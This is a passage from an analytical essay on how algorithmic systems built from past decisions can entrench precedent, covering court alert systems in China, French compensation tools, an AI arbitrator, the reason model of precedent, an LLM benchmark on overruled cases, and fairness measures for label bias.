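Thoral and colleagues warn that their system may "unintentionally reinforce majority opinions". They think it helps that the system displays a percentage and doesn't recommend anything, but that seems too hopeful. A doctor who reads "9%" learns that continuing would be unusual, which is half of what the expectation marker requires. The other half may come from the law. Thoral and colleagues note that in many places the professional standard determines whether treatment counts as futile, so a doctor who continues might feel that she has to explain herself. This is only a risk for now, because they have not tested how the system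 affects decisions. They recommend checking it against the views of the public, who in similar experiments were more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw treatment.

### Warnings to judges in China

Chinese courts have gone further than most in telling judges when they depart from past rulings. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts were testing an "abnormal judgment warning" for judgments that differed greatly from those in similar cases. In June 2020, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines requiring judges to search for similar cases in four situations. One, according to China Justice Observer, is when a panel disagrees about the law and plans to refer the question to a senior body within the court. In November 2021, the Supreme People's Court widened the requirement for the cases it hears itself, according to the same website's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval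 System*.

*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (University of Cologne, 2026) draws on fieldwork and documents to describe systems that compare a judge's draft with earlier rulings and official guidelines. The systems issue an alert if the draft diverges, and some automatically propose a correction. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person" to "algorithm-watching-person".

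These systems meet the correction marker almost literally. They also come close to meeting the expectation marker, since an alert flags a departure as something to explain. The two affect the law differently, because a judge who has to explain a departure may give a reason that later judges can adopt, while a judge who accepts an automatic correction leaves no such reason.

The Supreme People's Court's Case Database is the most likely example of codification. Supreme People's Court Monitor, a website that follows the court, reports that the database contained 4,338 edited cases that the court had reviewed and approved as examples for similar trials. Someone in authority therefore selected these outcomes, as the senior grant officer did with the panel's decisions. According to the University of Cologne account, internal court authorities also often define which cases count as similar, and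 this may matter more than anything in the software.

So Chinese law can still change under this system. If the Supreme People's Court decided that 140 was right, it could approve a few cases with awards of 140, and the same searches and alerts could then move other judges towards the new figure. But the system makes it harder for change to begin with a local judge who departs from the usual ruling and is followed by others. Valvoda and colleagues' worry about concentrated power fits China better than the worry about backward-looking data.

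Fieldwork can establish that the alerts exist and how judges experience them, but measuring whether they change judgments would require comparing drafts with final rulings, or courts with and without alerts. The best related evidence somewhat counts against a strong effect of official examples. Xu (2025), in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, analysed more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and disputes the common view that the Supreme People's Court's Guiding Cases are binding in practice. If judges do not treat even these officially chosen cases as binding, they may not treat a search result as binding either. But an alert reaches the judge before she issues the ruling. If she changes her draft because of it, the published judgment will look like any other, so a study of published judgments could easily miss the effect.

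### French judges and comparable awards

In March 2020, the French Ministry of Justice set up DataJust, a project to derive an indicative compensation scale for bodily injuries from appeal court decisions. The scale would have codified past awards as a guide to future ones. The ministry abandoned the project in early 2022 because making the algorithm reliable had proved too complex and would have taken too many resources. The episode therefore doesn't show whether such a scale would have kept awards close to past levels.

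Private publishers already sold tools with a similar purpose. In *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025) studied how judges at a court in a large French city used one of them, LexisNexis's JurisData Analytics. A judge enters criteria such as the parties' incomes, and the tool finds matching appeal decisions. The researchers compared judges who set injury compensation with judges who decide how much one spouse must pay the other after a divorce.

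One of the injury judges had a case about a man hurt in a street fight who said he worked as a mechanic and was going to take over his father's garage. His lawyer wanted €25,000 for the harm to his career, but there was little proof of either claim. The judge was torn between awarding nothing and a small sum. The tool found five or six similar decisions, including one from the appeal court in Fort-de-France, which had awarded €400 or €500 on similarly thin evidence. The judge awarded €2,000. He told the researchers that the earlier decision had inspired him, that he had taken its reasoning and not its amount, and that he would have reasoned the same way himself.

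French judges have to decide each case afresh, so the judge was careful to deny following a precedent. Hyde and colleagues take this as a sign that the risk is real in injury cases, where standard categories and a national reference guide already confine awards to narrow ranges. These judges also tend to side with the majority when in doubt.

A divorce judge reacted very differently in a case involving a highly paid husband and a fairly young wife who had stayed at home since before they had children. The tool found several similar marriages. The judge read the decisions, was not convinced by their reasons, and set an amount outside their range. She wondered only briefly whether she was being too strict. In the calculation, she gave the past a weight close to zero.

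So the weight seems to depend on the kind of case, and it may also depend on how busy the judge is. Another divorce judge admitted that when she was short of time, she felt tempted to look up what others had awarded before thinking about the case herself, which she called a trap. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a similar pattern in peer reviews for AI conferences, where the estimated share of text modified by language models was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

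The tool also returned no results when judges entered too many criteria. One judge complained that its most recent decisions dated from around 2016, although family life had changed since then. A judge who relied on it would be deferring to awards made several years earlier, which adds a further delay to the loop.

Lawyers can use these tools too. French judges have to stay within what the parties ask for, as several of them emphasised to the researchers. Suppose the lawyers on both sides look up past awards, find that 100 is usual, and ask for 110 and 90. A judge who thinks 140 is right can then award no more than 110, even if she has never opened the tool. Hyde and colleagues did not test this, but past awards could in this way constrain a judge who gives them no weight.

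Hyde and colleagues list the idea that such tools make decisions more alike as a hypothesis for further research. Their interviews are good evidence of how a few judges reasoned with the tool, and the mechanic's case is a plausible example of a ruling it influenced, but no one knows what that judge would have awarded without it. More uniform awards would also not obviously be an improvement. One judge defended regional differences by saying that people in Marseille might consider 100 fair where people in Dunkirk would say 200.

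### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private decision maker settle it. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The association and its international division announced that they had trained the system on their own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts (AAA-ICDR, 2025). *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, puts the number of awards at more than 1,500.

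According to AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a case goes through four steps.

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The system summarises the submissions, and the parties check that it has understood them.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the final award.

The parties can point out that the system has misread an invoice, but they never see its draft award. If the award follows a pattern that arbitrators ought to abandon, only the human arbitrator can correct it.

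The association can answer the accomplished-fact objection better than most builders can, because both sides must agree to use its system. If two companies choose to have their dispute settled the way the association's arbitrators have usually settled such disputes, they have accepted the bridge premise themselves. However, they can hardly know what they are accepting, because arbitration awards are often confidential. The expert-labelled examples could also help answer the objection if the experts marked some past awards as mistakes, but the association doesn't explain in its announcement or FAQ whether the experts labelled outcomes, reasoning or just facts.

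Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will review drafts instead of deciding cases independently. People tend to accept a machine's recommendations even when they contain errors, which is known as automation bias. If past awards consistently favoured a certain type of contract clause, the drafts would favour it too, and busy arbitrators might not correct this.

The markers give a mixed result. Officially, the human corrects the machine rather than the reverse. A draft award is something like a template, so there is some codification, but the arbitrator is free to rewrite it. The rules of the procedure can't settle whether arbitrators feel they need a special reason to change a draft, because that depends on their expectations.

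The association has published figures mainly on speed and cost. It reports that early testing cut the time to resolve a case by 20–25% and the cost by at least 35%. It also told Akin Gump that a typical case should take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice what the tests showed, so it is better treated as a hope. In February 2026, the association planned to extend the system to other industries and larger claims that year. Akin Gump was then waiting for more reliable data on how users rated the awards. In May, Gorer still relied on the association's own estimates of the savings.

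The association's 2025 documents do not state how often arbitrators revise the drafts or whether later versions will learn from awards that earlier versions drafted, and the calculation needs both facts. If arbitrators change very little and their awards go back into the training data, the weight is close to 1 and past awards will be very hard to depart from.

Arbitrators might leave a draft alone because it is right or because they have stopped checking, so even the revision rate would be ambiguous. The association could test this by having a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft. If reviewers substantially changed 5% of drafts, but arbitrators working alone reached a substantially different award in 25% of cases, seeing the draft would have changed the result in about one case in five. This wouldn't show that the drafts made the awards worse, since two arbitrators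 working alone might disagree with each other just as often.

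## Learning the reasons behind decisions, so that cases can be distinguished or overruled

A judge who finds that past awards are usually 100 still doesn't know whether the reasons for awarding 100 apply to the case in front of her. If she knew those reasons, she could follow them, point to something new that outweighs them, or conclude that they were bad reasons. Some researchers therefore propose systems that store the reasons for each decision as well as the outcome.

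### Ranking reasons

The philosopher John Horty developed the best-known proposal, the reason model of precedent, from earlier work by Grant Lamond. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) explains it with disputes about animals on aeroplanes.

A factor is a legally relevant fact that favours one side. The record of a case lists the factors present, the winner, and the reason the court gave, which must consist of factors favouring the winner. The court thereby ranks this reason above every reason the loser could have drawn from the same facts. A later court may rule either way, as long as it doesn't contradict an earlier ranking. Courts here state which reason prevailed, whereas GenEth had to infer from ethicists' verdicts how they weighed duties.

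Suppose an airline refuses to carry a passenger's dog, and she sues for discrimination. One factor, that the dog is her assistance animal (p1), favours her. Another, that the dog poses a safety or hygiene risk (d1), favours the airline. The court finds for the passenger because of p1, so p1 now outranks d1. In the next case, both factors are present, but the passenger also failed to tell the airline about the dog in advance (d2). The second court has three simple options.

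| Ruling | What it would add to the ranking | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger wins because of p1 | p1 outranks d2, and also d1 and d2 together | Yes |
| The airline wins because of d1 | d1 outranks p1 | No, the first court ranked them the other way |
| The airline wins because of d2 | d2 outranks p1 | Yes |

If the court chooses the last option, it distinguishes the precedent. It is free to do so because the first court never weighed an assistance animal against a lack of notice. The old ranking of p1 above d1 still holds, and the court adds a new one. Mullins emphasises that distinguishing only adds rankings.

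The court, not the reason model, has to decide whether a lack of notice *should* outweigh a passenger's need for her dog. The bridge premise is therefore narrower than the one for a model trained on outcomes. Users need to assume only that later decision makers ought to respect how earlier ones weighed the considerations before them, unless they have the authority to overrule those decisions. Common-law courts already accept this, but a charity would need an argument for it, perhaps that it owes the same treatment to applicants whose relevant circumstances are the same.

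A nearest-neighbour program instead finds the most similar past case and repeats its outcome. If the first dog case is the closest match, the program returns a win for the passenger whatever d2 stands for, even if the dog bit a flight attendant. A better learner trained on hundreds of labelled bite cases would learn that bites matter, but the first court to face a bite has no such cases. The reason model leaves the bite case open, which is better than deciding it from a case in which nobody considered bites.

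### What outcomes alone can support

Horty also formalised a rival account, the result model, which ignores courts' reasons. Under this model, a precedent binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it contains all the factors that favoured that side and no new factors that favour the other.

In one of Mullins's examples, a passenger with a leashed assistance dog wins against an airline despite the hygiene risk, and the court's stated reason is that the dog is an assistance animal. In the next case, the assistance dog poses the same risk but is not on a leash. Under the result model, the second court can rule for the airline, because a factor that favoured the first passenger is missing. Under the reason model, it must rule for the passenger, because the first court relied only on the dog being an assistance animal and ranked that above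 the risk.

If a file records only the factors and the winner, the leash could have been essential to the decision or irrelevant to it. A program trained on outcomes has to guess which from patterns in other cases, whereas a stated reason records what the court relied on. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which every factor favouring the winner counts as part of the court's reason. So a builder who has no reasons on file can still use the reason model, but the precedents will bind in far fewer cases.

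### Overruling and narrowing

When a court overrules a precedent, it removes the case from the record, along with any rankings that depend on it. If a court overrules the first dog case and no other case on record supports the same ranking, p1 no longer outranks d1, and the next airline can win on the hygiene risk alone.

That exception can be large. In the earlier example of a landmark ruling that allowed a claim after courts had rejected it 200 times, deleting one of the old cases would leave 199 others with the same ranking. But the system stores reasons, so its builders can search for every case in which the discredited reason prevailed over the one the court now prefers, which the builders of an outcome-only model cannot do. Deletion can also remove too much, since an old case may support other rankings that the court wanted to keep.

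Courts often do something milder, which Mullins calls restrictive reinterpretation. A court that doesn't want loose dogs on planes could reread the leashed-dog case as depending on both the assistance role and the leash. The record would still establish that the two factors together outweigh the hygiene risk, but no longer that the assistance role alone does. The House of Lords did this with the doctrine of common employment, which made employees, rather than their employers, liable for injuries to fellow employees. Before the doctrine was abolished, the Lords avoided applying it by confining earlier cases to employees engaged in the same activity.

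A court that reinterprets a precedent narrowly cannot read in a factor that was absent from the old case. But Mullins proves that if courts may reinterpret every precedent as narrowly as its facts allow, the reason model gives the same results as the result model. The reasons that courts wrote down would then have no binding force of their own.

Mullins replies that repeated use makes a reason harder to narrow. Suppose a second court also relied only on the assistance role, for a dog that had its own ticket but no leash. Nobody could then reread both cases as requiring a leash. A court could still reread only the first, but it would struggle to give a principled justification. Mullins also suggests limiting such narrowing to courts with the power to overrule. That seems sensible for software too. A program could flag a precedent that leads to a bad result and leave it to people with the right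 authority to narrow or delete it.

### When past decisions conflict

The original reason model assumes that past decisions are consistent, which is unrealistic for any large body of cases. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops Horty's suggestion for relaxing this assumption, which allows existing conflicts to remain but forbids a new ruling from adding another.

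Suppose one court ruled for the plaintiff because of p1, in a case with factors p1, p2 and d1. Another court ruled for the defendant because of d1, in a case with p1, d1 and d2. The two courts disagree about whether p1 outranks d1. A new case now has all four factors. The defendant cannot win on d1 alone, because this would rank d1 above p1 and p2 together, and the only court that has compared these ranked them the other way. But the defendant can win on d1 and d2 together, or the plaintiff on p1 and p2 together.

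Canavotto proves that a court always has at least one permitted ruling, even when precedents conflict. She also gives a quick way to check a proposed ruling. With 20 factors on each side, there are 2⁴⁰ pairs of opposing reasons, more than a trillion, but her method needs at most 300 comparisons if the record contains 100 wins for each side. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) addresses similar conflicts with models that include time and jurisdiction, which lawyers often use to decide which of two rulings prevails.

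Suppose all 1,000 of the grant panel's files contain the same two factors, urgent need and a missed deadline. The panel ranked need above the deadline in the 550 approvals and did the reverse in the 450 refusals. Under Canavotto's rule, the charity may decide either way for the next applicant with these factors, wherever she lives. The trained model and its cut-off turned the same files into a firm rule to fund everyone in district A and no one in district B. The reason model leaves the question open, which seems right because the panel never settled which factor matters more.

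The charity still has to decide whether need outranks the deadline. If it decides that need does and overrules the refusals, the new ranking applies in both districts. District can affect the ranking only if someone lists it as a factor, and a panel member who has to write "lives in district B" as the reason for a refusal will probably notice the problem.

### Whether the recorded reasons can be trusted

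An expert's written reasons can be rationalisations. The judges in the war-crimes experiment seemed to be influenced by sympathy for the defendant, but few judges would give that as a reason for reversing a conviction.

Even an insincere reason constrains later decisions somewhat. If the panel refuses a needy applicant from B because she missed the deadline, it has ranked the deadline above need. If it then approves an equally needy applicant from A who also missed the deadline, the two decisions conflict, and a program can detect this. But the panel can use almost any new factor to distinguish the cases. It could approve the applicant from A because she has a letter from her doctor, then refuse the next applicant from B because of an unsigned form. It could go on favouring A indefinitely without contradicting itself, so an auditor would still need to compare approval rates between the districts.

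Sometimes there is no official reason to record. Mullins notes that English courts still rarely state which reason their decision rests on, and that lawyers often settle on a reading only after later courts have applied the case. Anyone who enters the case in a database before then has to choose a reading themselves.

Someone must also code the factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that coders ascribe a factor when the facts fit a stereotypical pattern that gives a reason to find for one side. Deciding whether a particular wet and nervous dog fits the pattern "poses a hygiene risk" takes judgment. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, having people mark features separately produced more findings of violation than having people judge violations directly, so how a builder organises the coding could change the record.

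Another difficulty is that a judgment may not mention a relevant fact. If it never mentions a leash, Mullins warns against always assuming that the dog was loose. Even when a factor is definitely absent, its absence doesn't necessarily help the other side. In a trade secrets dispute, bribing one of the plaintiff's employees counts against the defendant, but having bribed nobody is no defence.

Coding is probably harder in ethics, which has no statutes or pleadings to suggest the categories. Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025), in *ApplE*, built a formal vocabulary for applied ethics that covers principles, intentions and consequences. They needed an ethicist to outline the categories and later to help with a medical example. They accept that classifying ethical principles accurately would be difficult, partly because people value them differently. Two coders could therefore read the same file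 and record different reasons in good faith.

### Language models as readers of precedent

The reason model could also be used outside court. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, includes the abstract of a 2023 talk by Canavotto about her work with Horty and Eric Pacuit. The three want to build a machine's norms piecemeal from many people's decisions in particular circumstances, and they discuss a robot childminder as a possible application.

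Suppose a father lets his daughter stay up on a school night because her grandmother is visiting. A robot that learns the reasons for decisions records that the visit outranks the school night. When the grandmother next visits, the girl has a fever. The robot has no ranking that covers fevers, so it could ask a parent and store the answer with the reason for it. A robot that had learned only how often the girl stayed up during visits might let her stay up again.

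Researchers can also apply the idea to existing systems. Canavotto writes that Peters and colleagues, and van Woerkom and colleagues, use a version of the reason model to analyse how machine-learning systems base their decisions on training data. Such an analysis could help people challenge a decision by arguing that their case differs from the training cases that support it. But finding a past case that would justify an output doesn't prove that the system relied on it.

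A builder could try to align a language model in a similar way, by giving it a file of decided cases with reasons and requiring it to follow or distinguish them. People could then correct the model by overruling a case, without retraining it. The model could also do much of the coding. However, it would have to recognise which cases are still good law.

*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* provides some evidence on this. Its researchers gave five language models the full text of 236 decisions in which the US Supreme Court explicitly overruled one or more of its precedents. The median length was about 17,600 words. One task was to name every precedent that the decision overruled. Another was to judge whether the decision had overruled a particular precedent, and the right answer was always "true". A third task swapped the two cases, asking whether the precedent had overruled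 the later decision, so the right answer was always "false". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Name the overruled cases | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.9 | 11.9 | 92.0 |

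Some of the mistakes would leave overruled precedents in the database. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled both *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*, but one response named only *Gathers*. A system that relied on this response would keep applying the ranking from *Booth*.

GPT-5 did best at confirming that a case had been overruled, but its errors were more dangerous. It wrongly answered "false" 55 times and answered "unknown" only 3 times, and a law librarian would have no particular reason to check the 55 wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "false" just 5 times and "unknown" 131 times, leaving 131 cases that she could check.

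GPT-5 was clearly weaker on older decisions. It named the overruled cases correctly in 82% of decisions since 1954 but in only 35% of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were 75% and 65%, a gap that could easily be due to chance because the older group contained only 17 decisions.

The scores probably don't measure legal understanding alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the overruled cases a third of the time but confirmed an overruling only 6% of the time, although confirming one should be easier. It mostly answered "unknown", which suggests that its score depended heavily on how readily it gave a definite answer. The researchers also left out cases that courts had merely distinguished or limited, which is a more serious limitation than the models' age. A system based on the reason model would constantly have to handle such cases, which takes more than finding the sentence in which a court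 announces an overruling.

### Fitting both the data and the law

A benefits office often has a statute and many past decisions, but few written reasons. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes that such institutions place a Bayesian network between a language model and the decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that depend on one another. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it.

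In Leonelli's hypothetical example, a network has arrows running to eligibility for a benefit from employment status, income, residence and contribution record, which are the conditions set by the statute. A language model reads the applicant's file and proposes a value for each condition. It finds strong evidence that she is unemployed but also weak signs of a regular income. The network flags this combination as unlikely, so the language model rechecks evidence such as bank statements and finds that she has no income. The network then calculates a 0.87 probability that she is eligible. If she disagrees with the result, she can challenge a particular entry, such as her contribution record.

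Programs can decide where the arrows in a network go by looking for dependencies in data, which researchers call structure learning. Leonelli objects that a network learned from past refusals captures what officials did, which may not be what the statute requires. The two may agree in most cases but differ in the ones that matter most, including those where past practice was wrong.

Suppose the statute requires applicants to live in the country but doesn't mention a fixed address. Of 1,000 applicants who meet every legal condition, 100 have no fixed address. Officials refused 80 of those 100, and 45 of the other 900. A structure-learning program will draw an arrow from address to eligibility, because the refusal rates are 80% and 5%. If the builder removes this arrow to comply with the statute, the network will fit the data less well. If she then estimates the refusal rate from the same files,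 the officials' mistake will remain in the network, spread evenly over all applicants as a refusal rate of 12.5% (125 out of 1,000).

For a clear statute, she can avoid this by taking the rule from the law and using data only for questions of fact. The table would give a probability of 1 that a person who meets the conditions is eligible, whatever officials decided. She could still use past files to estimate, for example, how often someone with no recorded wages has another income.

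This division works less well when the statute uses a word such as "reasonable", which past decisions may have given most of its practical meaning. A poor fit is also ambiguous, because the 80 refusals might come from an unlawful habit or from a valid regulation that the builder overlooked, and no measure of statistical fit can distinguish the two. Leonelli regards learning a structure that is both consistent with the data and legitimate under the law as an open problem, and warns that a badly specified network will produce coherent reasoning that is wrong. People may trust this reasoning more than a bare answer from a language model because they can follow every step.

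### Testing reasons against principles

A recorded reason may not be a good one, even if it is in a statute. Kim and colleagues, who made the naturalistic-fallacy charge, propose a hybrid method that tests reasons directly. It derives the conditions an action must meet from ethical principles, then uses observed facts to check whether the action meets them.

The method tests an action plan, which consists of an action and the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. Under the generalisation principle, an agent a must be able to rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act on them without making those reasons fail. In symbols, the condition is

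◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

C(x) means that the reasons apply to person x, and A(x) means that x performs the action. The arrow ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons to justify the action, P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it.

Kim and colleagues apply this to an ambulance driver, or the designer of a driverless ambulance, who plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would make the journey faster, on routine trips as well as in emergencies. If every ambulance did this, other drivers might get so used to sirens that they ignored them. The siren would then no longer make the journey faster, which was the reason for using it, so the plan would fail the test. Researchers could investigate empirically whether drivers would really ignore the sirens. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies would presumably pass, since drivers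 generally make way for ambulances now.

People's moral opinions can also be relevant facts. In some places, drivers think it wrong to pull out into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap. Nobody there expects it, so it is dangerous, and it violates a second principle, which requires agents to choose the action they can rationally believe will produce the most total benefit. Where drivers expect it and make allowances, it may be acceptable. A survey like the ones behind Delphi would be useful here as evidence of how drivers will react.

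The generalisation test depends on an honest statement of reasons. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. He fails the test because shops would increase their security if everyone did this. But he might pass if he added enough details about himself and the shop that his reasons applied to almost nobody else. Kim and colleagues rule this out by requiring him to state the most general conditions that he believes justify the theft. A program that receives only a written statement may be unable to tell whether he has done so.

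The principles also need a defence, and Kim and colleagues say they don't aim to provide a detailed one. All three principles seem to permit a plainly unfair policy, in which the charity refuses applicants because they live in district B. The policy passes the generalisation test because the applicants would still live in B if every charity did the same. If everyone is equally needy and the budget is fixed, giving all the money to district A does as much total good as sharing it. The third principle forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their consent, as murder or serious injury would, but it is not obvious that refusing a grant does this.

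Kim and colleagues accept that their principles may not be sufficient, and they mention alternatives to maximising total benefit, such as giving priority to the worst off or combining benefit with equity. The charity's plan could be wrong under a principle of equity. The charity would then have to explain why equity matters even when it does not increase the total benefit, and it would not find that explanation in its past decisions or in the logic of the test.

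## Changing what the model is trained to predict

A charity that has thousands of old decisions but no record of the reasons behind them can't build a system that ranks reasons. It can still train an ordinary statistical model if it stops treating the panel's recorded decision as the right answer. Researchers have suggested other standards, such as equal approval rates between groups, or the judgments people would make if they were better informed. Each standard depends on a value judgment that can't be inferred from the old decisions.

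### Fairness measures and the perfect copy

Developers often check a model with a fairness measure, a formula that compares how the model treats different groups. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) classify these measures by whether a model that reproduces every past label without error is certain to pass. If it is, they call the measure bias preserving, because a model can pass while repeating whatever bias the labels contain. If such a model can fail, they call the measure bias transforming.

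Equalised odds is bias preserving and demographic parity is bias transforming. Let Y be the panel's decision, Ŷ the model's decision (1 for a grant, 0 for a refusal) and G the applicant's district. Equalised odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

In words, among the applicants the panel approved, the model must fund the same share in each district, and likewise among those the panel refused. Demographic parity leaves out the panel's decision:

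P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

A perfect copy of the grant panel gives these results.

| Share that the copy funds | District A | District B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of applicants the panel approved | 350 of 350 | 200 of 200 | 0 |
| Of applicants the panel refused | 0 of 150 | 0 of 300 | 0 |
| Of all applicants | 350 of 500 (70%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 30 points |

The copy satisfies equalised odds exactly and misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points.

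Equalised odds can still catch a model that makes the panel's bias worse, but it can't reveal the bias the panel already had. For example, the cut-off that funded everyone in A and no one in B fails it by 100 points on both conditions. Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if a model could copy the past decisions perfectly without using the protected characteristic, such as race or sex.

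To achieve demographic parity, the charity has to depart from the panel's decisions in at least 150 of the 1,000 cases. For example, to fund 275 people in each district, it would refuse 75 people in A whom the panel approved and approve 75 in B whom the panel refused. A builder who scores models by their agreement with the panel will record these changes as lost accuracy, even though the panel's decisions are what is in dispute.

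But equal rates aren't always fair. Wachter and colleagues warn that lending at equal rates to groups with unequal incomes could bankrupt more people in the poorer group. A more flexible measure, conditional demographic parity, compares only people who are alike in some chosen respect. Suppose 400 applicants in A and 100 in B enclosed a letter from a social worker, and in both districts the panel approved 80% of applications with a letter and 30% of those without. This produces exactly 350 approvals in A and 200 in B. The gap disappears when the charity compares the districts separately for applicants with and without letters.

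Whether this clears the panel of bias depends on whether a letter is a good reason to fund someone. If B has very few social workers, it probably isn't. Wachter and colleagues call the choice of factors political. Because developers may pick factors that make their results look good, they want developers to publish the choice along with the resulting figures. Equalised odds is the special case in which the chosen factor is the old decision itself. A panel accused of bias can hardly defend itself by showing that the model treats people alike if the panel treated them alike.

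Their main example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, after the pandemic stopped exams. It adjusted grades to fit each school's past results, so a strong student at a school with weak results could have her grade capped by how earlier students had done. The algorithm looked reliable when judged by how well it reproduced past trends. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades in line with teachers' predictions, but this did not address why some schools had done badly.

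Wachter and colleagues also argue from EU law, which forbids indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. They argue that if a builder designs a model to satisfy a bias-preserving measure, a claimant can make an initial case of discrimination just by showing that past decisions in that field were unequal. The model's user must then show that no less harmful means would have served the same legitimate aim, which is hard when a bias-transforming measure was available.

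The argument concerns a hypothetical lawsuit and relies on reading EU law as aiming to correct inequality as well as to treat people alike. For countries whose law requires only equal treatment, Wachter and colleagues accept either kind of measure. Weerts (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, finds that lawyers and computer scientists both often leave their normative assumptions implicit. For these measures, the assumption to make explicit is which differences between groups are justified.

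### Learning from experts only where they agree

Demographic parity constrains a whole set of decisions but gives little help with choosing individuals. A charity that held a lottery giving every applicant a 55% chance would satisfy it, even if some applicants were desperate and others comfortable. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) keep a label for each case but draw it from two imperfect sources, experts' decisions and later outcomes.

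One application of the method is a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives about 15,000 calls a year. A call worker decides whether to send a social worker to the home, with help from a model that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from the family. This target is narrow and can miss children who are at risk in families that need support rather than separation. The method is meant to capture such cases too.

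1. Train a model to predict the call workers' decisions.
2. Select the cases in which the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%.
3. Check that no single worker is responsible for that confidence. Only one worker handles each call, and some may work mostly at night, so a confident prediction could reflect one person's habits. The researchers calculate how far the prediction would move if each worker's cases counted slightly more, and they drop cases in which a few workers have most of the influence.
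4. Use the workers' decision as the label in the remaining cases, and the observed outcome in all the others.
5. Train the final model on these mixed labels.

The method would discard the grant panel's decisions, along with any prejudice in them, because approval rates of 70% and 40% are both far from 95% agreement. The model would then learn only from outcomes, such as whether the household kept its home. But if the panel had refused 97% of applicants from B, the method could have treated those refusals as expert knowledge and kept the prejudice behind them.

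Simulations by De-Arteaga and colleagues show the same thing. They took real records of emergency patients and simulated 20 experts deciding which patients needed priority. They defined the right answer as giving priority to patients who were later hospitalised, were over 65 or reported severe pain, but the outcome label recorded only hospitalisation. The table gives the AUC against the right answer, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

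| What the simulated experts do | Outcomes only | Experts only | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away 72% of younger, pain-free patients who will be hospitalised, but judge others well | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| Turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

In the first row, a model trained only on the experts' decisions does worse than chance, but those decisions still improve the mixed model because the method uses them only where the experts agree. In the last row, adding the experts' decisions makes the results much worse.

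De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using demographic parity to flag possible prejudice in expert decisions. They measure how much the gap between men and women changes when mixed labels replace outcomes. The gap changed by 59 percentage points when every expert turned away every woman, compared with 10 to 21 points in three simulations with less extreme bias. A large change doesn't prove prejudice, since two groups can differ in what they need, but builders can use it to decide where to look.

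The researchers then used 46,544 real calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a model. Among the calls that workers had sent for investigation, they checked whether those the models ranked as most urgent ended in removal of the child, an offer of services, or substantiated allegations. Training on mixed labels considerably improved results on services and substantiation without losing accuracy on removal, but it barely changed the racial mix of the highest-scoring calls. Black children were involved in 40.5% of all calls. In the highest-scoring quarter, their share was 50.0% with the mixed-label model, 48.8% with the model trained on removals, and 51.9% with the model of call workers' decisions.

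This is encouraging, but services and substantiation are also decisions, made by the social worker who visits. The improvement shows that when call workers agree, they predict well what a better-informed colleague will conclude. If call workers and visiting social workers share a prejudice against certain families, a call worker's decision based on that prejudice would count as a success.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that mixing the labels helps on average if, in the selected cases, the experts' decision is closer to the truth than the recorded outcome. They acknowledge that nobody can test this condition with the data alone. Defenders of ethicists' labels need the same bridge premise, but here it only has to hold in cases where the experts are nearly unanimous.

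### Predicting what people would judge if they knew more

Experts who share a prejudice might reject it if they noticed it. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a project to model the judgments people would make if they were informed, rational and impartial. The idea comes from ideal observer theory in moral philosophy. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat an ideal observer's disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong, without claiming that it makes the act wrong.

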